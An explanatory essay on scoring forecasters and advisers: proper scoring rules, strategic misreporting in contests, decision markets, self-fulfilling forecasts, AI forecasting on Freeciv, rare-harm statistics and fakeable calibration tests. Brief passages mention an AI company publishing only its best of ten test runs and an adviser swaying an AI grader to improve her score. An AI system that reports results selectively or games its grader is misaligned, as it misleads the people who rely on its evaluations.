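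An honest forecaster can even have no chance of winning a competition. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice always loses even though her forecast was exactly right.

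Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters typically do best by exaggerating their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. A client can partly undo this by revising the forecasts, but must judge how much each forecaster wants to win.

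Some contestants do tailor their forecasts to finish high in the rankings. In 2017 Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, ran a contest to predict the results of American college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues recount that the winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Rank also matters in more serious contests. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, gave the title of superforecaster to the top 2% of its participants.

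*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that honesty may not be the best way to win a forecasting competition even when there are many questions, though many people have assumed otherwise. Suppose one forecaster knows that each event has a 90% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If she says 90%, she beats them as long as more than 70% of the events go the likely way. If she says 70%, she needs just over 60%. She therefore improves her chance of winning by moving her forecasts towards her rivals'. Weak forecasters gain by making extreme forecasts instead.

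This example proves the point in principle, but the leader has very little reason to misreport, because an honest leader would lose less than once in a thousand contests over 32 questions. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. The outsider who gambles is the bigger worry, especially in a short contest with many entrants.

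One remedy is to pay everyone according to their own score instead of awarding a single prize. That makes honesty optimal again, at least for people who don't mind risk, but it requires many small payments and attracts much less publicity than a prize like the $1,000,000 Netflix offered for the best film-rating algorithm. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) keep some of the competition by paying each forecaster her score minus the average score of the others. As with subtracting a baseline's score, honesty remains her best policy.

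Witkowski and colleagues turn this difference into a chance of winning a single prize. In their example, two forecasters believe an event is 80% and 90% likely. If the first reports 80%, she has a 48.5% chance of winning if the event happens and a 58.5% chance if it doesn't. Given her belief, that is a 50.5% chance overall, against 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty gives her the better chance, but the winner is now chosen almost at random. They prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed formula can always make honesty strictly best, so some randomness is unavoidable.

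If each question has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries, luck matters less as the number of independent questions grows, but it takes a great many questions. Frongillo and colleagues calculated how many would guarantee a winner close to the best forecaster in the field. For 100 forecasters, 95% confidence and a fairly loose standard of "close", their formulas give about 1,500 questions for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest, and about 444,000 for the lotteries. These are worst-case guarantees, so a real contest might need far fewer. They also designed a method that needs roughly as few questions as an ordinary contest, but it keeps forecasts only approximately honest and still picks the winner partly by chance.

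Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that no organiser of a meaningful competition seems to have used either method, partly because both involve randomness. Their own method, WOMAC, involves no randomness and grades each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, chosen afterwards to best fit the outcomes. Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens anyway. The usual score penalises a forecaster who sensibly said 6%, while WOMAC might compare her forecast with a combined figure of 4%, which is close to hers. On real forecasting data, WOMAC scores predicted later performance better than ordinary scores did. But Srinivasan and colleagues haven't proved that honesty is optimal under WOMAC itself, and the method could undervalue someone who knows something that none of the other forecasters do.

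Publishing scores without a prize can still create a winner-take-all competition if clients all hire the top-ranked adviser.

### Protecting a reputation

An adviser may also worry about what a forecast will make people think of her. In *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), the adviser wants the same outcome as the decision-maker, but the decision-maker suspects that she may be biased towards one option. She has a reason to lie because she doesn't want to look biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys no information. She may have good motives for caring, since people who think she is biased will ignore her next time.

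Suppose a committee asks an economist whether a subsidy will work. The committee thinks she is equally likely to be biased or honest. A biased economist would say yes whatever the evidence, and an honest one would be right 80% of the time. She says yes, and the subsidy works. The committee should now lower the probability that she is honest from 50% to 44% (0.8/1.8), because a biased economist was certain to say yes and an honest one was not. If she had said no, the committee would have concluded that she was honest, even though her answer was wrong.

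So a single correct forecast can damage a good adviser's reputation, but a long scored record can repair it. If subsidies work half the time, the biased economist will be right in about half her cases and the honest one in 80% of hers. The difference will usually be clear after twenty or thirty cases, but that may take decades if the committee considers one subsidy a year.

Advisers who want to look well informed, as opposed to unbiased, have a reason to repeat the common view. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a recession at 10%, and an adviser has private evidence that one is coming, of a kind that is right 70% of the time. She should then put the chance at about 21%. If clients only check whether her call was right, her safest call is still "no recession", which is also what they expect a well-informed person to say. If she makes that call, clients learn nothing from her evidence.

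Logging probabilities helps, because the adviser can say 21% and clients can see that the risk has doubled. But saying 21% instead of 10% lowers her expected Brier penalty by only 0.011, so a mild fear of looking foolish could still lead her to say 10%.

A record keeper can reduce the pressure to misreport by collecting forecasts before advisers see each other's and withholding advisers' names until the outcome is known. Clients then can't judge an adviser by how her forecast sounds, but they also can't tell whose forecast they are relying on. That is a problem if the record is meant to help them choose an adviser.

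### Choosing what goes on the record

An adviser who keeps her own log can improve her score without learning more about the subject, most simply by deleting failures. Suppose she forecasts a hundred events that each have a 60% chance, 60 of them happen, and she deletes half of the 40 that don't. The log then shows 60 events and 20 non-events, so 75% of the events on it happened. If she plans to do this, she scores best by forecasting 75%, even though she believes 60%. Selective deletion therefore hides bad forecasts and also rewards exaggeration, even under a proper scoring rule.

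A badly designed average can have the same effect even when nobody deletes anything. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) gives the example of an event that has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance afterwards. If the event happens, the question closes, and the forecast from the first half determines the whole score. If it doesn't, forecasters can safely say 0% throughout the second half, which lowers their average penalty. As a result, a forecaster who says 75% in the first half has an expected penalty of 0.15, while one who honestly says 60% has an expected penalty of 0.168.

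The same paper considers whether the Good Judgment Project could have gained a 10% to 20% advantage in the IARPA tournament by exploiting an improper scoring rule. It concludes that the project would have won anyway, since its superforecasters were reportedly 35% to 72% more accurate than any other research team. The fault in the averaging is still serious for anyone comparing forecasters separated by smaller margins. A record keeper can avoid it by fixing in advance how much each day or question counts, whatever the outcome.

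Choosing easy questions is harder to prevent, because an adviser can do it without removing anything from the log, much as a surgeon can improve her figures by avoiding risky patients. Subtracting a baseline's score removes the benefit of questions that everyone can answer, but the adviser can still look for questions on which the baseline is poor. The usual solution is to have someone else choose the questions and to enter the baseline forecast for any she skips, so that skipping adds nothing to her score. But a standard list may leave out the subjects she knows best, or the ones her clients most need to know about.

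A record keeper can also refuse vague claims, but this requires paying someone to write precise questions and settle disputes, and it excludes some useful advice. For example, "Your co-founder is going to be a problem" may be an adviser's most valuable warning, but it is hard to turn into a question that a stranger could grade.

Electronic timestamps are cheap protection against backdating and later edits, but they don't show that a log is complete. An adviser could timestamp one forecast that a share price will rise and another that it will fall, then reveal only the correct one. An AI company could run ten versions of a system on the same questions and publish only the best set of results. To prevent this, advisers have to tell a record keeper in advance which forecasts or test runs will count, and the record keeper has to publish all of them. If the advisers pay the record keeper, he has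 a reason to be lenient with them.

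## How can advice be scored when only the chosen option is tried?

If a doctor advises surgery and the patient agrees, we can see how the patient does afterwards but not how he would have done without it. The doctor's advice compared forecasts of both outcomes, but only the forecast for surgery can be scored.

Some recommendations can be scored even when they aren't followed. A share price moves in much the same way whether or not one small investor buys, so a record keeper can work out what every recommendation would have earned. For such cases, *Beyond Self-Resolution* describes a score equal to the value of the recommended option, even if the client didn't take it. Surgery is different because the choice to operate changes the patient's outcome.

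Scoring only the chosen option can also corrupt the advice. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of recovery with surgery and a 10% chance without it. His doctor knows this, and he will take whichever option she rates higher. Her Brier score will cover only that option. If she is honest, he has the operation and her expected penalty is 0.24. If he goes without surgery, the outcome is easier to predict and her expected penalty is only 0.09. She can therefore expect a better score if she falsely says that surgery has a 5% chance of working. He then declines it, and she is scored on her accurate 10% forecast while the false one goes untested. After a thousand such patients, her scored forecasts would be extremely well calibrated, but about 500 fewer patients would have recovered than if she had been honest.

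Subtracting a baseline's score doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-in-three chance of profiting and wind a two-in-five chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one in three. If she says so, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because her wind forecast matches the current one. If she reports her true forecast for solar but claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar, which she believes is the worse option, and she expects to earn 1/9 on the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast.

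The economist Robin Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which people forecast the result of each option by betting, and the organiser cancels bets on the options not taken. Othman and Sandholm pointed out that cancelling these bets gives forecasters a reason to lie.

### Giving every option a chance

One solution is to choose partly at random. In Chen, Kash and colleagues' *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being tried, then divides the adviser's score for the option he tries by the chance it had. If an option has probability c of being tried, its score counts with probability c but is multiplied by 1/c. These factors cancel, so the adviser's expected score is the same as if the decision-maker had tried every option.

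Suppose the patient follows the higher forecast 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time. The penalty on the less favoured option is then multiplied by 20, because that option is tried only one time in 20. An honest doctor expects a total penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. If she says that surgery has a 5% chance, her expected penalty on that forecast rises to 0.54 and her total to 0.63, so she can no longer lower her penalty by steering the patient away from surgery.

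Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question he never marks. If he might mark any question, and gives more weight to those he rarely marks, students have a reason to work on all of them.

The method sometimes requires the decision-maker to do what he believes is wrong. With a 5% lottery, 25 fewer patients in every thousand recover. He can reduce the harm by lowering the chance, but the scores then become erratic. At a chance of one in a thousand, only about ten patients in 10,000 would get the less favoured option, and each of their penalties would be multiplied by a thousand. If one of them recovered without surgery, the doctor's honest 10% forecast would add 810 points to her total penalty, which is expected to be about 3,300 for all 10,000 patients. Chen and colleagues show that if the scores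 are payments, the most the decision-maker might have to pay grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

He may also struggle to convince advisers that he will go through with it. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they do have to trust that every option has some chance of being chosen. That is plausible for a website testing two layouts, but much less so for a surgeon whose patient has just heard that one option is six times as likely to work.

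Chen and colleagues prove that a market can't make honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance of being chosen, and that the exceptions for a single adviser are too rare to be much use. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that the decision-maker can sometimes use a fixed rule instead of a lottery if several advisers report without seeing each other's reports. Each adviser is unsure what the others will say, so from her point of view any option might still win.

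### Paying for a good recommendation

A decision-maker who won't choose at random can ask for less information. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an adviser who recommends one option and forecasts its result, and a decision-maker who always follows the recommendation. They ask which scores give the adviser an incentive to be honest in both the recommendation and the forecast.

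In the simplest case, an option either succeeds or fails. On a scale where higher is better, an honest adviser who believes an option will succeed with probability q expects a Brier score of −q(1−q). This curve is U-shaped, so she expects the same score from an option certain to fail as from one certain to succeed. For her to recommend the option most likely to succeed, her expected score must increase with q throughout the range from 0 to 1.

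Adding a bonus of 1 whenever the recommended option succeeds does this. An adviser who states p then expects

q − q(1−q) − (p−q)² = q² − (p−q)².

The last term still makes it best to state p = q, and the doctor's expected score is then q², which is highest for the best option. She now expects a score of 0.36 if she recommends surgery and 0.01 if she recommends doing without. A bonus of 0.5 would be too small. Her expected score for an option with a 40% chance of success would be −0.24 + 0.20 = −0.04, so she would prefer to recommend one that was certain to fail, which would score zero.

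A similar bonus is unavoidable. Proper scoring rules can be built from tangents to a curve, and the curve's slope at any point equals what the adviser gets for a success minus what she gets for a failure. If the curve rises, she must get more when her recommendation succeeds.

The adviser receives 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure, as if she had paid p² for 2p shares that are each worth 1 if the option succeeds. The price per share rises as she buys more, and she stops when the next share costs exactly what she thinks it is worth, so the size of her purchase reveals her probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, even with more than two outcomes, every rule that never rewards a dishonest recommendation or forecast amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. The only exceptions are degenerate cases such as a fixed fee, which gives her no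 reason to be honest.

So a score that rewards good recommendations without randomisation brings the stake back, though it can be much milder than liability. If the adviser has no other interest in the decision, a share worth a few pence gives her the right incentive, and adding a fixed fee can ensure she never has to pay anything. The client gets no compensation. In a public table the shares could be points, which matter only if future clients read them.

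Adding those points makes a forecast record partly a record of outcomes, so a doctor can raise her score by choosing healthier patients, just as a surgeon can improve her mortality figures. The doctor's expected score is 0.81 for a patient with a 90% chance of recovery and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance.

The decision-maker also learns less than he might want. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that he can reward the adviser for accurately stating the expected value of the recommended option, but not for predicting anything else about its results. For example, if he separately rewarded her for a precise estimate of the risk of paralysis, she would have a reason to recommend operations whose complications are easy to predict.

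When there are several advisers, this result usually rules out letting any of them profit from failure. An ordinary market rewards a sceptic who bets against a bad project, but when the decision-maker relies on her advice, she could profit by giving advice that makes the project fail. Advisers who know nothing useful can still earn money from their shares, unless the decision-maker sets each share by how valuable he expects that adviser's information to be.

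*Beyond Self-Resolution* discusses a scheme by Hudson that avoids shares by scoring advisers against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. If two advisers know the same things, steering the client towards a predictable option helps both equally, so neither gains on the other. The solar example shows why they need to know the same things, since the expert profited from an option she understood better than the market did. The scheme could also fail if the advisers cooperate.

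### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can alter events even when nobody is choosing between listed options. Suppose a widely read analyst forecasts whether a bank will fail. If she says 5%, depositors stay and the chance is 5%. If she says 98%, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 98%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.048 for the first and 0.020 for the second, so she gets a better score by starting a bank run.

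Warnings have the opposite problem. An engineer says that a dam has a 90% chance of failing this winter, so the owner lowers the water and the dam holds. In a plain log, she gets a penalty of 0.81 for advice that may have prevented a flood. She could instead have made a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if a stated condition is met, such as "90% if the water stays at its present level". Lowering the water would then have cancelled the forecast, and she would have received no penalty or credit.

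According to *Beyond Self-Resolution*, ordinary proper scoring works only if the adviser's report does not change the probabilities of the outcome used to score her. This condition fails in both cases. The report can influence the client's decision as long as that decision does not affect the outcome, as when a small investor's decision does not affect a share price.

An adviser can also break the condition by influencing the grader instead of the event. Suppose the true chance is 50%, but saying 60% persuades the grader to record a success 60% of the time. Saying 60% instead of 50% then lowers her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.24. This is a risk when an AI model reads an adviser's report before judging whether she was right. If the grader is easy enough to sway, larger rewards for accuracy don't help, because the reward for swaying the grader grows at the same rate. Giving a randomly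 chosen half of the cases to an independent grader would halve the adviser's influence, provided she can't predict which half.

### Conditional and causal forecasts by AI

A correct conditional forecast can still be bad advice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election. They may win because the economy is already bad, in which case the correct answer is yes even if their policies do no harm.

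The error can be large. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad on election day, and the opposition wins 80% of the time when it is bad and 20% when it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy stays bad 70% of the time and a good one turns bad 20% of the time. The conditional forecast of a bad economy next year is then 60% if the opposition wins and 30% if it loses, even though the result of the election makes no difference. Voters need the causal forecast, which is what would happen if only the winner changed. If a lottery chose the winner, the two forecasts would agree, because a lottery doesn't depend on the state of the economy.

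AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but not necessarily on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI forecasters, found in about late 2025 that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what such questions meant. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions and expected it to improve gradually. They planned to have a better measure within a few months.

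An AI system could forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, such as whether there is a war or the economy is already weak, and compare combinations that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, but that nobody has studied how well it works. This method will still give a wrong answer if the list leaves out a circumstance that matters.

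The institute has also built a test in which the alternatives can be tried. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give the forecaster a written report on it. They can then copy the saved game, change one thing, play on and score the forecasts against what happens in the altered game, which would be impossible with a patient.

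Each causal trial either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or gave the civilisation 500 gold. All nine models compared made better forecasts of the altered world when told about the change. The average improvement ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

In a further check on one model, Claude Opus 4.5, adding an "if" clause that changed nothing barely moved its Brier score, from 0.169 to 0.165. With the real change of government, the score worsened to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the wording. But always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so in this trial the model reacted to the change without predicting well.

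The Freeciv study describes its causal trials as a demonstration. Because luck also affects each game, it suggests replaying the same starting point many times and scoring forecasts against how often an event occurs. On ordinary questions, the ranking of 30 models in Freeciv correlated moderately (0.43) with their ranking on a real-world test. It is unknown whether skill at causal questions carries over from the game.

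### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Even the chosen option may take decades to produce a result. Someone who follows pension advice at 30 will learn at 70 whether it was good, by which time the adviser has probably retired.

Scoring advisers on short-term forecasts instead can favour the wrong one. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities in Freeciv, such as a civilisation's treasury or population, by giving a range of values. Models that scored higher on general ability tests tended to forecast more accurately 30 turns ahead (correlation 0.67) but less accurately 210 turns ahead (−0.42). The same reversal appeared in American measles records from before the vaccine, where the correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty weeks.

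The more capable models detected rapid growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, then were badly wrong when the growth stopped. The problem didn't show up on yes-or-no questions, because a Brier score doesn't measure how far a quantity ended up from the estimate. On those questions, the more capable models still did better in the longest Freeciv forecasts. Short records are therefore risky when something is growing fast and could suddenly stop. They aren't always misleading, since Merrill and colleagues found no such reversal for influenza or for series that grew in a straight line.

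Another substitute is a proxy, an earlier or easier measurement that stands in for the result. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses proxies to handle untried options. A manager choosing between two programmers could give both a trial task and score an adviser on how well she predicts the results. He sees both results whichever programmer he hires, so he can always hire the better one, and the adviser gains nothing by disparaging the other. But her incentive is now to predict the trial results, which may not show who will still be doing good work in three years. Similarly, a drug can shrink a tumour without helping the patient live longer.

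When there is no usable proxy, a record keeper can score advisers against each other, giving each a point when she agrees with the majority of her colleagues. Suppose each adviser has independent evidence that is right 70% of the time, and the majority of her colleagues is right 90% of the time. She agrees with them 66% of the time if she reports her evidence honestly (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), but only 34% of the time if she reports the opposite. Honest reporting therefore earns her more points on average, even if nobody ever learns the truth, as long as the others are honest too.

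Advisers could also all agree to say "yes" and earn every point. If they all trained on the same mistaken textbook, they would score well for repeating its mistake, and an adviser who found the mistake would lose points for saying so.

The record keeper could instead score a forecast against a later one. For example, a 2026 forecast about 2060 could be scored against what well-informed forecasters say in 2036, then scored again when 2060 arrives. The adviser would get a provisional grade within ten years, but she would have a reason to predict what forecasters will believe in 2036, even if she expects them to be wrong.

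## How long a record does it take to tell skill from luck or trickery?

An adviser may owe a good score to luck, even when every outcome is known on time and the grading is fair. Suppose Ann and Bob forecast a long series of independent events, each with a 70% chance of happening. Ann always says 70% and Bob always says 60%. Ann is the better forecaster, but after 30 events Bob still has about a one-in-four chance of having the better Brier score.

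Ann's score is better whenever more than 65% of the events happen, because 65% is halfway between the two forecasts. She therefore needs a record long enough to show that the true rate is above 65%. Over n events, the observed rate typically differs from the true 70% by about one standard error, which is √(0.7 × 0.3/n). Statisticians commonly set two requirements. If the advisers were equally good, luck should produce a convincing gap in only 5% of comparisons, which puts the bar at 1.96 standard errors above 65%. Ann should also clear that bar 80% of the time, which takes another 0.84. The five points between 65% and 70% must therefore cover 2.8 standard errors:

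0.05 = 2.8 × √(0.21/n), so n = 0.21 × (2.8/0.05)² ≈ 660.

If Bob says 72% instead, the halfway point is 71%, one point from the truth, and n rises to about 16,500. Halving the gap between the two forecasts quadruples the number of questions needed.

| Bob's forecast (truth and Ann: 70%) | Questions needed | Time at one per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 165 | 8 months |
| 60% | 660 | 2½ years |
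| 65% | 2,600 | 10 years |
| 72% | 16,500 | 63 years |

A career is too short to show which of two good human advisers is better, but it can take little time to tell a good adviser from an ignorant one. The forecaster who correctly sorts days into 10% and 90% chances of rain scores an average of 0.12 better per day than someone who says 30% every day, and that daily difference has a standard deviation of about 0.25. By the same method, telling them apart takes (2.8 × 0.25/0.12)², or about 35 days.

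These figures assume that the questions are independent, and correlated errors can make thousands of cases only as informative as a few. They also assume that the client chose Ann before looking at the scores. If he picks the best of 100 advisers afterwards, two or three will look convincingly better than a rival by luck. To keep the chance of any such false result to about 5%, he has to raise the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.5 standard errors, which increases the number of questions Ann needs from 660 to nearly 1,600.

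### Harms too rare to count

A doctor whose advice very rarely kills anyone may go a whole career without a death. If the chance of harm in each case is r, the chance of n cases without harm is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n cases without harm rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without harm, or a thousand years for a surgeon who operates 300 times a year.

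A single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases. Even an adviser whose true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, half the maximum the client accepts, has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 cases.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by RAND, an American research organisation, applies this arithmetic to self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so even a large number of deaths is a very low rate per mile. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles with 95% confidence. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Waymo's much larger driverless fleet has since covered a comparable distance.

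*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody builds such a car without taking many precautions, so the clean miles should be judged by how much they add to the confidence people had before driving began. For example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in a million cases, and think that otherwise it has a design flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000. After only 30,000 cases without a failure, they can be more than 99% sure that it has no such flaw.

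This reasoning is sounder than starting from nothing, but it is less useful to a stranger. The 90% came from the engineers, so a client who can't check it still has to trust them. The mailing-list message also defends the simple calculation as a check on overoptimism, since people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

### Disasters that a good record hides

When disasters are rare, a track record can also make the worse adviser look better. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of collapsing each year. One analyst says 1% every year, and another says 0%. The bank has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of surviving the decade. If it does, the analyst who said 0% has a perfect Brier score, and the analyst who correctly said 1% has a slightly worse one. A client who chose the analyst with the better ten-year score would choose the wrong one about nine times in ten. The client would have to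 wait about 300 years for a 95% chance of seeing a collapse.

An adviser can do this on purpose and charge for it. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) invent a fund manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat US Treasury bills by ten percentage points a year. He has no idea how to do it, so he sells 111 options, each obliging him to pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens before the year ends. In *Hedge Fund Wizards* (2007), their version for general readers, the event might be a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida.

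The buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per option, and Oz puts the $111 million into Treasury bills at 4%. In nine years out of ten, he owes the option holders nothing and reports a return of 15.5% before fees. In the other one, the option holders take $111 million and his investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and he can expect to earn more than $19 million over that time.

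More generally, a manager without skill can't raise the expected value of a fund, but he can arrange to multiply it by x with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. To fake an extra 3% a year for ten years, he has to end up with 1.03¹⁰, or about 1.34, times what the safe investment would have grown to, so he succeeds 74% of the time. Smaller gains are easier to fake. He can fake an extra 1% a year for ten years 91% of the time, but an extra 20% only 16% of the time.

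Requiring more frequent reports doesn't help here. Foster and Young point out that if the manager had to report every day, he could fake each day's small gain with near certainty, and his chance of faking the whole decade would still be 74%. To leave a faker less than a 5% chance, an honest manager would have to grow the money to 20 times what the safe investment would have produced, which takes about a century if he beats it by 3% a year.

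It's hard to tell whether many managers do this deliberately. Foster and Young cite a study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many funds invested in shares had returns like those of someone who sells insurance against a market crash. Foster and Young note that this doesn't prove intent.

Making the manager deposit money that she loses if the fund crashes would not keep out fakers who don't mind risk. Suppose the deposit is $10 million and earns only the safe return. A skilled manager who can beat that return by 3% a year would have gained an extra $3.4 million over ten years by investing the money herself, so she won't take the job for a fee of less than $3.4 million. A faker offered the same terms has a 74% chance of earning the $3.4 million and a 26% chance of losing the $10 million, so he breaks even on average. Any fee that attracts the skilled manager therefore also attracts him.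 A bigger deposit doesn't help, because the skilled manager gives up more by making it and needs a proportionally higher fee.

Requiring the manager to invest in her own fund doesn't deter her from faking skill either. She can offset her share of the losses with bets outside the fund, and even if the client could forbid that, the fees would still make faking worthwhile. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), extends the result to postponed bonuses and to clawbacks, which let the client recover bonuses already paid.

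According to *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, seeing the manager's positions and strategies does help. That supports half of Taleb and Sandis's case. They were right to ask for the portfolio, since seeing Oz's would expose him, but knowing only that he had money at stake would reveal very little. *Hedge Fund Wizards* also suggests that managers could guarantee a limit on losses, much as carmakers offer warranties. But by Foster and Young's own argument about deposits, a guarantee backed by enough money to deter fakers might also deter skilled managers.

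Scores can resist this trick better than pay can. Foster and Young note that some performance measures are immune to manipulation. One is the logarithm of the fund's growth relative to the safe investment. Like the log score, it falls without limit as the fund's loss approaches 100%, so a faker's expected score is very low even though he usually does well. Pay can't match this because no client could collect a penalty that large. But the immunity holds only on average, so a faker who has just had a lucky decade still has a good score.

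*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay. It proposes contracts that remove a manager's incentive to fake skill, in a model where investors learn about her skill from her returns and her excess returns shrink as she manages more money.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Oz needed a market in which to sell his options, but a forecaster can pass a calibration test using only written records and coin flips.

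A forecaster who repeats the long-run average every day stays calibrated only if she knows that average and the climate doesn't change. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that calibration requires neither condition. Their 2011 survey, *Calibration*, explains that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can be almost certain of ending up calibrated, whatever the weather does.

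One way to do it, based on a 1999 proof by Foster, is for the forecaster to say only 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, and to tally how often it rained after each number. It can't have rained less often than forecast after 0%, or more often than forecast after 100%. If one of her numbers has no error, she uses that one. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring numbers where it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher. Suppose they are 30% and 40%, with five rainy days too many after 30% and five too few after 40%.

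The forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to say 30% or 40% next. Rain then either worsens the 30% tally or improves the 40% tally, with equal chances, and a dry day has the opposite effect on each. Her gains and losses therefore roughly cancel on average, whatever the weather. When one tally is further off than the other, she weights the coin so that they still cancel. Her errors grow much more slowly than the number of days, and using a finer scale of percentages reduces the remaining error.

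She needs the coin because, if anyone could predict her forecasts, an adversary who controlled the weather could send rain whenever she said less than 50% and sunshine whenever she said 50% or more, and she would be badly calibrated for ever. The trick also needs a long record. The proof in Foster and Vohra's survey works when the number of forecasts is much larger than the cube of the number of steps on the scale, which means well over a thousand forecasts with steps of ten points.

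Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) observe in *A Nonmanipulable Test* that this is good news for a forecaster who only wants to be calibrated, because she can guarantee it. But a client who wants to know whether she understands the weather learns nothing from the test, because he could have predicted the result before her first forecast.

The client could check more closely. Suppose the weather always alternates between two dry days and two wet ones. A forecaster who says 50% every day passes the ordinary calibration test, and passes again if the client checks odd and even days separately. But a check of only the days that follow two dry ones would catch her, because it always rains on those days. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises well can still, in the long run, pass every check of this kind that a computer could carry out, all at the same time.

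### Which tests can an ignorant forecaster pass?

In 2003, Sandroni proved a much broader result about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If, for example, such a test has at least a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are, then someone who knows nothing about the subject also has a way to pass at least 95% of the time, however events turn out.

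Foster and Vohra explain the proof as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the forecaster could just repeat them and she would pass the test. The minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, implies that she can do just as well without the announcement if both players can randomise. So some random way of choosing forecasts must work whatever nature does. Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help, because she can treat it as a lottery over the tests the client might use and prepare for that lottery.

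In 2008, Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline for passing anyone. Such a test can fail a forecaster at any time, and she counts as passing until it does. An ignorant forecaster can still pass, provided the decision to fail her never depends on what she would have forecast for later periods. Shmaya then showed that even a test that fails forecasters only on an infinite record can be passed the same way if it uses only the forecasts they actually made. In *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015), Olszewski calls the field "strategic hypothesis testing".

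The theorems are correct, but they assume a client who rules out nothing about how the world might work, so he has to be ready to pass a truthful forecaster of any process at all. Real clients know more than that. Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Weinstein studied processes that a forecaster can eventually finish learning from data. Their test requires the forecaster to name a date by which she will know enough to make sharp predictions about long-run frequencies. If the process is of this kind, only an informed forecaster can pass.

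The client could also ask for a complete theory instead of one forecast at a time. In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, before the first outcome, the forecaster gives the probability of rain after every possible sequence of past weather. For each theory, the test picks a set of sequences that would almost never occur if the theory were true, and rejects the theory if one of them occurs. Olszewski and Sandroni build these sets so that, whatever random method an ignorant forecaster uses to choose her theory, she is certain to fail on some sequences.

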